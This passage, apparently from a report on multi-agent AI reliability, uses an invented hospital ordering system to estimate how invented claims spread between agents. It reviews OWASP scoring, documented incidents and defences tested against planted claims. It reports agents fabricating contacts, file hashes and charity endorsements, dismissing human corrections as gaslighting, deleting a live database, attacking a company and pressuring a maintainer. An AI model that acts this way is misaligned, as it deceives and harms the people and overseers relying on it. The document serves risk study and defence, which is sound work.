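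- Construct validity: does the measure capture the problem? Counting expressions of doubt would miss a planner that calls a figure doubtful and uses it anyway.
- External validity: would the agents behave the same way with real suppliers and a year of accumulated memory?
- Consequential validity: what would happen if the hospital relied on the test and the test was wrong?

No single test answers all five questions, so Reid and colleagues combine several. They simulate the whole system, study its logs and messages, and compare it with baselines such as a single agent or a human team. For example, 7.2 bad orders a month is an improvement if the hospital's staff used to make ten. They also recommend benchmarks for individual abilities and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

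A team applies these tools in stages, each with more potential for harm than the last. It begins with simplified simulations, moves to a realistic but isolated sandbox, then runs a small pilot and finally deploys the system with monitoring. If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, the team should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues warn that a pilot can look too good because people watch it more closely than they will watch the full system. If a pharmacist checks every order in the hospital's pilot, she may be the reason no deliveries are late, so the hospital should record each error she catches.

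Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and real use. With a factor of 3, the hospital would plan for about 22 bad orders a month instead of 7.2. They advise larger factors for complex simulations of the real world but give no values, so the choice is a matter of judgement. If a test produces no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the upper bound instead avoids that problem, but a bound of 300 bad orders a month is too loose to be of much use. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer interventions and adversarial tests to many repetitions under normal conditions.

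Parts of the report are dated. It describes agents as typically accepting flawed input without question, but Anthropic's 2026 experiment with the lying scout found that a newer model often noticed when reports conflicted. Such differences between models make the advice to retest after every change more useful. Reid and colleagues count an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as effectively a different agent, so the hospital's 50% and 30% figures would be out of date after any such change.

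### Guidance published in 2026

In the Gradient Institute's follow-up, Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever agents hand over work, retrieve documents, or use memory and tools, and measuring whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

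They would test human reviewers in a similar way, by slipping outputs known to be wrong into the queue of work awaiting approval. For cases taken from past work, the organisation first establishes the right answers with enough time and resources, then sees how many errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. Testing under a normal workload matters if the hospital replaces its reviewer agent with a person, who could miss a much smaller share of errors in a quiet trial than at the end of a long queue.

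The follow-up describes what remains unsolved. Agents adapt to one another, the links between them change, and a system can behave differently from the same starting point, so good tests need many repetitions and become expensive. Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what existing tests evaluate and what happens in use. Public records won't fill that gap soon. Incident databases mostly contain harms that became public, and organisations keep quieter failures to themselves, so the hospital can't look up how often other hospitals' agents invent delivery times.

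In the United States, NIST has concentrated on how evaluators report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers language models and agent systems. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with every score and not generalising beyond what the test was meant to cover. Under that advice, the hospital's testers would report "no bad orders in 300 runs, upper bound 1%" and name the suppliers they had included.

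A separate NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applies statistical models to benchmark results. NIST's *New Report*, which announced it, lists unstated assumptions and poorly measured uncertainty among the weaknesses of common practice. The statistical models can estimate how difficult each test item is. At the hospital, they could show whether the reviewer misses 30% of every kind of error or nearly all of a few difficult kinds. This would affect how well its miss rate on the test predicts its miss rate on new jobs.

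NIST also asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, including assessments of agents. A custom test makes sense for the hospital because it most needs to know what its agents do when a supplier's page lacks a delivery time.

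### The objection about false precision

If all five probabilities are guesses, the figure of 7.2 bad orders a month is also a guess, and its decimal place comes only from the multiplication. A manager who sees the figure in a risk register may mistake it for a measurement and trust it more than an honest "we don't know".

One remedy is to give a range for every step and show how far each range moves the answer when the other four numbers stay fixed:

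| Step | Central estimate | Plausible range | Bad orders a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in the notes | 2% | 1–4% | 3.6–14.4 |
| Passed on without doubt | 60% | 40–80% | 4.8–9.6 |
| Planner adopts it | 50% | 30–70% | 4.3–10.1 |
| Reviewer misses it | 30% | 15–60% | 3.6–14.4 |
| Buyer orders on it | 40% | 20–60% | 3.6–10.8 |

The hospital gets one bad order about every three months if all five numbers are at their lowest, and 81 a month if all are at their highest. Neither extreme is likely. If the team is 90% confident in each range and its errors in the five estimates are unrelated, a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale gives between 1.5 and 19 bad orders a month. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a team that is too optimistic about one agent may well be too optimistic about the others.

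That is a wide range, but some decisions don't depend on the uncertain numbers. A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's cuts bad orders by 70%, and one that misses 80% of what the first missed cuts them by 20%. These percentages are the same whether the researcher makes false claims on 1% of jobs or 4%, so the hospital can compare the two reviewers without knowing the true rate.

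Comparing different paths to harm is harder, because the unknown numbers no longer cancel. If wrong delivery times cause between 1.5 and 19 bad orders a month and wrong product codes cause between 5 and 40, the ranges overlap too much to rank the two with confidence. Some evidence suggests that the ranking of effects is easier to predict than their size. When Yu and colleagues predicted the effects of planted errors in ten subject areas, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.81, though it was as low as 0.50 in one area. Their average error in the size of the effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.49, on measurements that run from 0 to 1.

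Ranges also can't correct for a path nobody included. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe an episode in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them there was no list. The hospital's chain has no step in which one agent manufactures evidence for another's claim, or in which a claim returns after the reviewer has caught it. Its estimate of 7.2 bad orders covers only one path, so bad orders from any other path would add to that total.

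Whether the estimate is good enough depends on the decision. If the hospital could tolerate 50 bad orders a month, the whole range from 1.5 to 19 is acceptable, provided the team hasn't missed a major path. If it could tolerate only one, the system isn't ready. If the limit is ten, the range is too wide to decide, and the testers should start by planting faulty plans among those the reviewer checks, because its miss rate is among the least certain of the five numbers and one of the easiest to measure.

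## How severe can the harm be?

An estimate of seven bad orders a month counts a late box of printer paper and a late cancer drug as one each. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 99 out of 100 bad orders cost the hospital $500 in express shipping, and the hundredth involves a drug with no substitute and costs $500,000 in cancelled treatments and emergency purchases. The average bad order then costs $5,495, and the rare one accounts for 91% of that. At 7.2 bad orders a month, the hospital would face the expensive kind about once every 14 months. A six-month pilot would have a 65% chance of ending without an expensive bad order.

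### What makes a false claim costly

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues leave the rating of severity to each organisation, but they suggest asking how far the harm from a failure can spread, how quickly, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it can set off other failures. They would ask this about individuals and society as well as the organisation, because a shortage that does the hospital little harm can seriously harm a patient.

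How much harm a false claim can do when it spreads between agents depends mainly on five properties of the system. The table compares a buyer that drafts orders for a pharmacist to approve with a buyer that places them itself. In both versions, the planner works 30 days ahead, and the stock will run out on day 30. The planner relies on the false delivery time of 5 days, so it schedules the order for day 25. The true delivery time is 25 days, so the hospital should order by day 5.

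| Property | Buyer drafts orders | Buyer places orders |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Low: nothing happens until the pharmacist approves | High: the buyer can spend the hospital's money |
| Can the action be undone? | Yes: the pharmacist changes the date | Barely: the hospital can cancel the order but can't recover the lost days |
| How many systems rely on the claim? | Few: the agents that read the notes or the memory | More: also the warehouse and the clinics that book patients |
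| How long does it stay hidden? | About a day, if the pharmacist reads the draft promptly | 30 days, until the delivery fails to arrive |
| Does it persist in memory? | Yes | Yes |

It is easy to misjudge whether the action can be undone. The harm comes from the buyer failing to place an order by day 5, so cancelling the late order doesn't help. For the same reason, the pharmacist's approval prevents the shortage only if she sees the draft in the first five days. If the software shows it to her on day 25, when the order is due, the supplies will be 20 days late even if she rejects it.

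Drafting doesn't correct errors in memory. If the pharmacist corrects the date but nobody corrects the stored delivery time, the planner will use 5 days again for the next order.

The milder ratings also assume that the pharmacist actually checks the agents' drafts. Reid and colleagues give two reasons why she may check less well over time. People tend to over-trust a system that is usually right (automation bias), and they lose skills they no longer practise. After five years of approving drafts, the hospital's staff may no longer know which other supplier to call when the agents fail. The same bad order could then do more harm than it would today, even if the agents' error rate hasn't changed.

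### OWASP's severity score

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's draft system, AIVSS, raises that score to account for what an agent can do with a flaw. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In OWASP's example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret it and email the results to a competitor.

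An assessor calculates the score in four steps:

1. Rate the underlying flaw with CVSS version 4.0. This is the base score, B.
2. Score ten properties of the agent system as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full), and add them up to get F.
3. Choose a threat multiplier, T. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
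4. Choose a mitigation factor, M. It is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has validated. The default is 1.00.

The score is then:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M

The term 10 − B is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's properties add part of that gap to the base score. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and calls 9.0–10.0 critical, 7.0–8.9 high, 4.0–6.9 medium and 0.1–3.9 low.

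"Agent Cascading Failures" is one of the ten core risks that OWASP scores this way. OWASP defines it as starting with a security compromise, but lists "Hallucination Propagation" among its forms and accepts that this can begin by accident. In the worked example, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-service agent, which passes it on, and the agents downstream go into error states. OWASP gives this attack a base score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8.0. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, which brings the final score to 9.4, rated critical.

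Even the base score in that example is debatable. OWASP describes the first agent as passing the message along without being compromised, yet rates that agent's loss of availability as high.

For the hospital, the ten properties might come out as follows when the buyer places orders:

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | The buyer spends money without a signature |
| Tools | 0.5 | The agents can write only to the purchasing system and the memory |
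| Natural language | 1 | Written notes drive the plan and the purchase |
| Context | 0.5 | The agents use stock levels and suppliers' pages, little else |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The researcher may invent a figure in one run and not in the next |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs keep messages but not sources |
| Persistence | 1 | The memory lasts between orders |
| Changing identity | 0 | Each agent has one fixed account |
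| Multi-agent interaction | 1 | Five agents depend on one another |
| Self-modification | 0 | The agents can't change their own code or tools |

These add up to 6.5. The CVSS base score is harder to set because it depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what access the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something first. An invented delivery time has no attacker, so the team has to make up a number. If it picks 5.0 and keeps the defaults, the score is 5 + 5 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 8.15, which rounds to 8.2 and is rated high.

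All four inputs involve judgement. Changing them has these effects:

| Choice | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.2 | High |
| Base score of 3.0 | 7.4 | High |
| Base score of 7.1, as in OWASP's example | 8.9 | High |
| Threat multiplier of 0.50, because nobody has an exploit | 6.6 | Medium |
| Buyer only drafts orders (autonomy 0) | 7.7 | High |
| Buyer only drafts, and approval counts as a partial safeguard | 6.4 | Medium |

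The made-up base score has a fairly small effect on the result, because a lower base leaves more room for the agents' properties to raise the score. Cutting the base from 5.0 to 3.0 lowers the result by only about 0.7. The threat multiplier matters more. OWASP designed it for exploits and doesn't explain how to set it for an accident, so a team could justify either 0.97 or 0.50. Choosing 0.50 lowers the hospital's rating from high to medium.

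Removing the buyer's power to spend money lowers the score by only half a point, although it changed four of the five ratings in the earlier comparison. All ten properties carry equal weight, so spending without approval counts as much as using natural language. No property covers whether an action can be undone or how long an error stays hidden. The assessor could account for the difference between printer paper and a cancer drug only indirectly, through the base score.

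OWASP's own examples have the same weakness. The extortion of one chief executive with a deepfake scores 9.3, while an agent that shuts off a city's water supply because of false data scores 9.2. OWASP cautions that its scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distance between them, so assessors shouldn't average them and should treat findings in the same band as equivalent. Following that advice still means treating the extortion and the water shutoff as equally severe.

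The mitigation factor can lower a score too far. A system with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7, so it can't rank above medium even if it controls a city's water supply. OWASP calls the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The list of properties is probably more useful to the hospital than the total. When the uplift is large compared with the base score, OWASP advises teams to restrict what the agents can do before working on the underlying flaw. OWASP is also drafting a decision-tree method to go with the score, which may suit accidents better because a tree can include a direct question about what happens if the drug runs out.

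### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-documented cases come from the AI Village. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day by the time of Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent keeps a memory file, updates it after every 40 actions and condenses it when it gets too long.

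The list of 93 contacts that o3 invented misled other agents but did little damage. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the loss at eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, the digital fingerprints of files, for files that didn't exist. (A Claude model wrote that timeline, which carries a warning about inaccuracies.) An agent that read only the message could easily take a hash as proof that someone had opened the file.

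The contact list was meant to bring people to an event, and 23 came anyway, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. o3 had also invented a budget for the event, and another agent negotiated with a venue before learning that the venue cost $7,500. The invented budget wasted only time because the agents had no money, but agents with a company credit card might have signed a contract with the venue.

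A second case reached people outside the project. The agents had built an online tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and they emailed charities to promote it. One charity, Heifer International, declined twice. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". Later emails from Claude agents said Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Kozobarich quotes another email that credited the tool with cutting manual screening time by 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections and interpreted it correctly. Its memory contained both the rejection and the "social proof" claim, but its emails relied on the claim.

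Over two weeks the agents tried to send about 300 emails for this project and for a puzzle game. Most contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, which happened to limit the harm from the false statements.

No agent had given the others a false endorsement to use in the puzzle-game emails, but after five to ten messages most of the agents were inventing their own, including testimonials from teachers. So the charity emails might have contained false endorsements even without Sonnet 4.5's message, though probably not the same one. The case is also hard to classify as accidental. AI Village found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning, but the false claims all served the agents' goal.

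Kozobarich describes a third case, from a game in which a secret saboteur had to hide a reference to an egg in shared code. DeepSeek's agent mistook GPT-5's uneven indentation for a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. In a company where agents can revoke one another's access, the same mistake could stop real work.

In other cases, the only agent misled was the one that invented the claim. One example is the Replit coding agent that hallucinated a fake database and deleted the real one, since OWASP mentions no other agent that relied on its false results. The deletion was more destructive than any of the three Village cases, and no claim had to spread because the agent itself had permission to delete a live database.

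Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the Village's agents, believed for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how the other agents talked it through basic network tests that disproved the idea, and it retracted the claim in one afternoon. Other agents helped correct the false belief in this case, but the project's staff had asked them to help, so they knew from the start that something was wrong.

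Anderson reviews three of the best-known multi-agent incidents that didn't depend on a hallucination. In the July 2026 isolation failure, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, during security testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human attackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents to carry out.

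Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven more failures from two weeks in which twenty researchers tested agents in a live laboratory. These include agents obeying people who weren't their owners. Such incidents are good evidence that groups of agents can do serious harm, but they provide little evidence about hallucinations, so it is a mistake to cite the Hugging Face attack in support of OWASP's T5.

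None of these cases shows how often agents mislead each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had run for more than 1,427 hours when AI Village published *Saving Gemini*, and nobody has counted the true claims that agents passed on correctly in that time. People write up the Village's failures because they are striking and often funny, whereas companies have an incentive not to publicise theirs. Reid and colleagues expect public reports to stay scarce until a system fails spectacularly.

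The hospital therefore can't estimate a rate from these cases. They do show that agents mislead one another without researchers planting a claim. The small losses are not very reassuring, because the Village's agents had no money and controlled little that mattered. Most of the models involved date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### From a false claim to a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm to a very large number of people, or harm that a society can't readily reverse. Reid and colleagues argue that a catastrophe could occur even if a single organisation controls all the agents. Banks, energy providers, health networks and government departments are likely to run large multi-agent systems, and an ordinary failure in one of these systems could affect millions of people.

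Their argument is closer to the hospital's problem than a better-known warning from Hammond and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). As Anderson quotes it, groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". A shared false belief needs no new goal. Agents could do exactly what their owners want, on the basis of something untrue:

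- In finance, analysis agents at several firms adopt the same false report of a bank's losses and sell its shares together. Reid and colleagues describe correlated, mistaken trades that destabilise part of a market.
- In infrastructure, an agent that runs a water plant acts on a false reading. In OWASP's invented example, malware supplies the reading, but another agent could also hallucinate it while summarising a sensor log.
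- In health, the agents of many hospitals adopt the same wrong dose or delivery time.
- In military warning, several agents report a missile launch to a commander who has minutes to decide, and all of them are repeating one misread signal.

Each of these would take about six steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent makes a false claim about something important | Strong: found in experiments and in logs of ordinary work |
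| Other agents adopt it | Strong that it happens, but measured rates run from near zero to 100% |
| Checks miss it because the checkers share a model or a source | Moderate: researchers have measured shared errors in tests, not in critical systems |
| Agents in many organisations hold the claim at the same time | Weak: plausible if they use the same models, but with no documented case |
| They act on it before people can intervene | Weak: single agents have done damage this way, but no documented group has done so because of a shared hallucination |
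| The damage exceeds what people can repair | None from AI agents, only older accidents and invented scenarios |

The older accidents involved no language models, but they show how much the last two steps depend on speed and on independent evidence. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. In 1979, a training scenario of a Soviet missile attack appeared on live US warning displays. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. If they had received only summaries based on the displays, they would have had no independent evidence to check.

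### Reliability problem or something more?

One view is that this is still a reliability problem, though sometimes an expensive one. A hallucination has no aim and can't adapt when someone blocks it. To cause a catastrophe, it has to get past every check by luck, and engineers have long experience of adding checks and limiting what a faulty part can do. People also discover many false claims when events contradict them, as the hospital will on day 30 when it finds that delivery takes longer than 5 days. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, not from agents that schemed. If so, better models should reduce the problem, and some newer ones already detect conflicting reports that older ones missed.

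The documented cases fit this view. In the worst of the hallucination cases above, an agent deleted a database without help from other agents.

People who think the problem goes further usually point to scale, speed and shared models. The argument about shared models is the most important, because it challenges the assumption in many reliability calculations that errors are independent. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance, in any week, of running out of a certain drug because an agent invented a delivery time. If their errors are independent, about one hospital runs out each week and can borrow from a neighbour. The chance that ten or more run out in the same week is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all 100 use the same agents, and that a gap on a supplier's page leads all of these agents to invent the same delivery time. No hospital runs out in most weeks, but about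 once every two years all 100 run out together and cannot borrow from each other.

Each hospital's risk is 1% a week in both cases, so no hospital could tell the cases apart by testing its own agents. Cautious management can make the shared failure more likely. Reid and colleagues warn that if a government or large company standardises on one model because it is easier to test and control, any flaw in that model will be present everywhere it is used.

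Anderson also worries that a shared codebase or a popular website could trigger misaligned behaviour in many agents at once, a risk he thinks AI companies underestimate. A false statement on a popular page could reach just as many agents. But he also reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread from agent to agent and found the risk easy to mitigate at present, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

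Human correction may also be less dependable than the reliability view implies. Kozobarich describes Village agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting, and one later recorded the episode as a moment when the group chose to trust its own experience. Those agents could only waste time, but a group that could buy, trade or shut something down might have kept doing so despite the correction.

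The evidence doesn't support treating a shared hallucination as a likely cause of catastrophe today, because nobody has documented the harm extending from one organisation to many. But the small losses so far are little evidence that it can't, since they come from agents with little authority and from failures inside single systems. The hospital can reasonably treat its own late orders as a reliability problem. A company that supplies the same agents to 100 hospitals faces a different risk, and to estimate it the company would need to know how often those agents invent the same figure in the same week.

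## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

Five steps must occur before an invented delivery time leads the hospital to place a bad order, and most safeguards make one of those steps less likely. Halving any one of the five probabilities halves the estimated 7.2 bad orders a month, so the hospital can start with whichever is easiest to halve. But the reductions from several safeguards don't simply add up, because an early check leaves mostly subtle errors for the later ones.

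| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not found" as an allowed answer, and a page reference for every figure | The researcher writes a false figure | The page exists but doesn't support the figure | Somebody has to fill the gaps |
| Marks of doubt that stay with a claim | The summariser passes the figure on as fact | The next agent ignores the mark | More jobs on hold |
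| Screening of messages | The planner adopts the figure | No evidence exists for or against it | Several times as much computing |
| Rules for shared memory | A later order reuses the figure | The entry has a plausible but wrong source | Some true facts stay out |
| A reviewer with its own evidence | The reviewer misses the error | Both agents read the same outdated page | An extra search for each plan |
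| Human approval | The buyer places the order | Too many orders for anyone to read | Staff time |
| Spare stock and cautious defaults | The late order causes a shortage | The error is larger than the margin | Storage and expired stock |

### Secondary validation needs other evidence

For cascading hallucinations (T5), OWASP recommends checking agents' output, comparing several sources, and requiring secondary validation of AI-generated knowledge before anyone uses it in a critical decision. It gives no figures for how well these measures work, and it warns that validation will be as hard to scale as human review.

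The value of the advice depends on what the validator checks. The hospital's reviewer already provides secondary validation, but it only compares the plan with the summary. Two more reviewers with the same instructions would approve the plan too. A reviewer that opened the supplier's page would find no delivery time there and have a reason to stop the order.

In the six-agent discussions under attack, Jamshidi tested a defence that checked claims against external sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily cut off the worst ones. Together these measures reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. External checking alone reduced it to 8.9%, weighting alone to 9.7% and cutting agents off alone to 10.4%. The full defence added about 17% overhead compared with an unprotected group. Without an attack, it lowered the share of false claims only from 0.6% to 0.4%, so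 most of the measured benefit was against planted claims.

The validator can be the same model that wrote the answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can catch errors in its own work because the checker has a narrower task, can compare several attempts, and can look up or recalculate a particular claim. The model had the same tools when it wrote the answer but may never have used them on that claim.

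In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a fabrication. The hospital's error may be hard to notice for a similar reason, since the sign of trouble is a missing source. If every delivery time must come with a page reference, an ordinary program can reliably reject any entry without one and search the cited page for the number. It would still accept a page on which "5 days" is the deadline for returns.

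### The lineage graph

Xie and colleagues built a protective layer that screens messages between agents. In terms of their model of how claims spread, it is meant to lower the chance of adoption and raise the chance of recovery. The agents keep their roles, and the layout stays the same. The layer processes each message in four stages:

1. **Splitting.** A language model divides the message into atomic claims. Some concern the outside world, such as a delivery time. Others concern the task, such as a spending limit.
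2. **Labelling.** A smaller model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. The label is green if the confirmed claims imply the new one, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. **Verifying.** Speed mode verifies no yellow claims and forwards them with a mark of uncertainty. Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as summarisers and decision-makers, and Strict mode verifies all of them. To verify a claim, the layer searches for outside evidence and a language model judges it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
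4. **Returning or releasing.** If any claim is red, the layer holds back the message. The sender receives the rejected claims, the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the red claims and releases the rest, so that the job doesn't stall.

These labels rely on a lineage graph, which stores each claim with its source and time and links it to claims that support or contradict it. A yellow claim stays unverified in the graph, so it can't help confirm a later one. Investigators can also run old logs through the layer to find which agent introduced a false claim.

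At the hospital, "5 days" would be yellow, since no confirmed information implies or contradicts it. Strict mode would check it when the researcher sent it, and balanced mode would check it when the summariser passed it on. If the search found no delivery time, the figure would still reach the planner in every mode, marked as doubtful. The hospital would therefore also need a rule that the buyer can't place an order based on a yellow figure.

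Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They planted false claims with no framing, as company policy, or as an urgent security fix. They also tested three other defences. Reflection has each agent review its own output before sending it, AGrail checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard checks which agent may act next.

| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per usable product | Time |
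|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |
| Lineage layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Lineage layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Lineage layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out most false claims, but they usually left no usable product in which a false claim could appear. Their average token use looks low because it includes only successful runs. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, AGrail uses roughly 180,000 tokens for each usable product, compared with about 24,000 for Speed mode.

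The paper's main result is that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs. This figure is an average for Speed mode across three frameworks and three forms of claim, including bare claims, which seldom affected the final product even without protection. For the two persuasive forms alone, the average is about 86%. The worst result was 58.3%, for claims presented as company policy in LangGraph. Strict mode raised that to 85.0%. Extra verification didn't help against false security emergencies in LangGraph, where all three modes achieved 76.7%.

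The layer also uses more tokens and takes longer. In a separate test, unprotected runs used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. By that rough comparison, Speed mode needs about three times as many tokens and Strict mode about eight times as many. Three extra minutes would be too long for a trading system, though the hospital could probably wait that long for an order.

Detecting a doubtful claim isn't enough if the next agent can still use it. Xie and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the layer one at a time. When they kept the screening but no longer blocked and returned messages, only 3.1% of final products were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any protection, although this version used 34,991 tokens.

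These tests are weaker evidence about accidental errors, because the planted claims came from a simulated attacker and two of the three forms were designed to persuade. The third, a bare claim, is closer to a hallucination, but the layer has less to prevent in that case. The testers also planted one known error at the start of each job, whereas real hallucinations can appear at any stage and several can occur together. They counted adoption as yes or no, which could miss an agent that only partly relied on a claim. They verified claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, but in the hospital's hardest cases no document contains the answer.

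### What may enter shared memory

Blocking a message protects the current order, but the hospital also has to keep the figure out of later orders. OWASP recommends recording the source of every memory update, having other agents and an external check validate the update before it persists, and letting old entries expire. It also recommends snapshots so that a team can restore an earlier version of the memory, but restoring one removes the true entries added since along with the false one. A team can repair the memory more selectively if it has a record of which conclusions relied on the false entry, like the one Chae and colleagues tested.

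In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a more formal version of such rules, which they call auditable belief updates. By an agent's belief they mean a stored claim that can influence what the agent does, together with its evidence. An agent can't simply overwrite a belief. Each change goes through three steps:

- **Propose.** A language model extracts the new claim, the passages that support it and the size of the proposed change.
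- **Verify.** Software looks up the documents, senders and dates, and traces each source to its origin. Two pages that copied the same report count as one source.
- **Commit.** The system accepts the change, accepts a smaller change, holds it for further checks or rejects it. It records the reason.

A change can go ahead only if its evidence is traceable and good enough. Even then, a formula limits how far the strength of a belief can move at once:

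maximum change = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the remaining uncertainty about the claim, and r measures signs of undue influence, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. All three run from 0 to 1, and η (eta) sets the overall scale. If η is 1, a belief can move by up to 0.81 with good evidence (Q = 0.9, u = 0.1, r = 0), but by at most 0.15 with mediocre evidence and some pressure (Q = 0.5, u = 0.5, r = 0.4). A separate check adds up successive changes, so many small steps can't together exceed what the evidence supports.

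The hospital's "5 days" shows no sign of pressure, so r would be near zero and give no protection. Requiring traceable evidence would stop the figure if the researcher left the source blank. If the researcher cited an irrelevant page, the outcome would depend on how well a model judged whether the page supported the claim.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype, but only against manipulation. In the most relevant test, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini faced four rounds of misleading updates, some from several sources with one hidden origin. The agent alone saved 74 of 240 unsafe updates. It saved 24 with a list of approved sources and none with the full system. The full system also allowed all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. Without the check for shared origins and the running total, the agent again saved 74 unsafe updates.

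Zero in 240 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. In another test, on deceptive requests with images, a model without protection gave unsafe responses to 67.9% of the requests. The prototype reduced this to 8.2%, but wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A stricter check reduced unsafe responses further, to 3.7%, but blocked 25% of harmless cases. Li and colleagues leave forged sources and corrupted source registries for future tests. None of their experiments measured whether the system stops an accidental hallucination from spreading between agents. The check for shared origins is still promising for that purpose, because it could recognise a comparison site that had copied the hospital's own guess.

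### Signatures, votes and mixed models

To counter poisoned communication between agents (T12), OWASP recommends authenticating messages cryptographically and requiring several agents to agree before critical decisions. Both measures are reasonable against an outsider who alters messages, but neither establishes that a delivery time is correct.

A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show that the message is true. The sender's software calculates the signature from the text and a secret key, and the signature is equally valid whether the text says "5 days" or "25 days". Signatures do make a provenance record more trustworthy.

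A consensus can fail for the same reason as the reviewer's approval. If all the voters rely on the same summary, they can all wrongly agree on 5 days. Even voters that work separately tend to make the same mistakes, which is why the panel of nine judges was worth about two independent votes.

The usual response is to build the reviewers on different models, and several measurements support it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even in a fresh session that didn't identify the author. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, for strong reasoning models, checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked itself.

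Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come as much from the outside model's ability as from using a different model. A lightweight outside model was no better than the original one.

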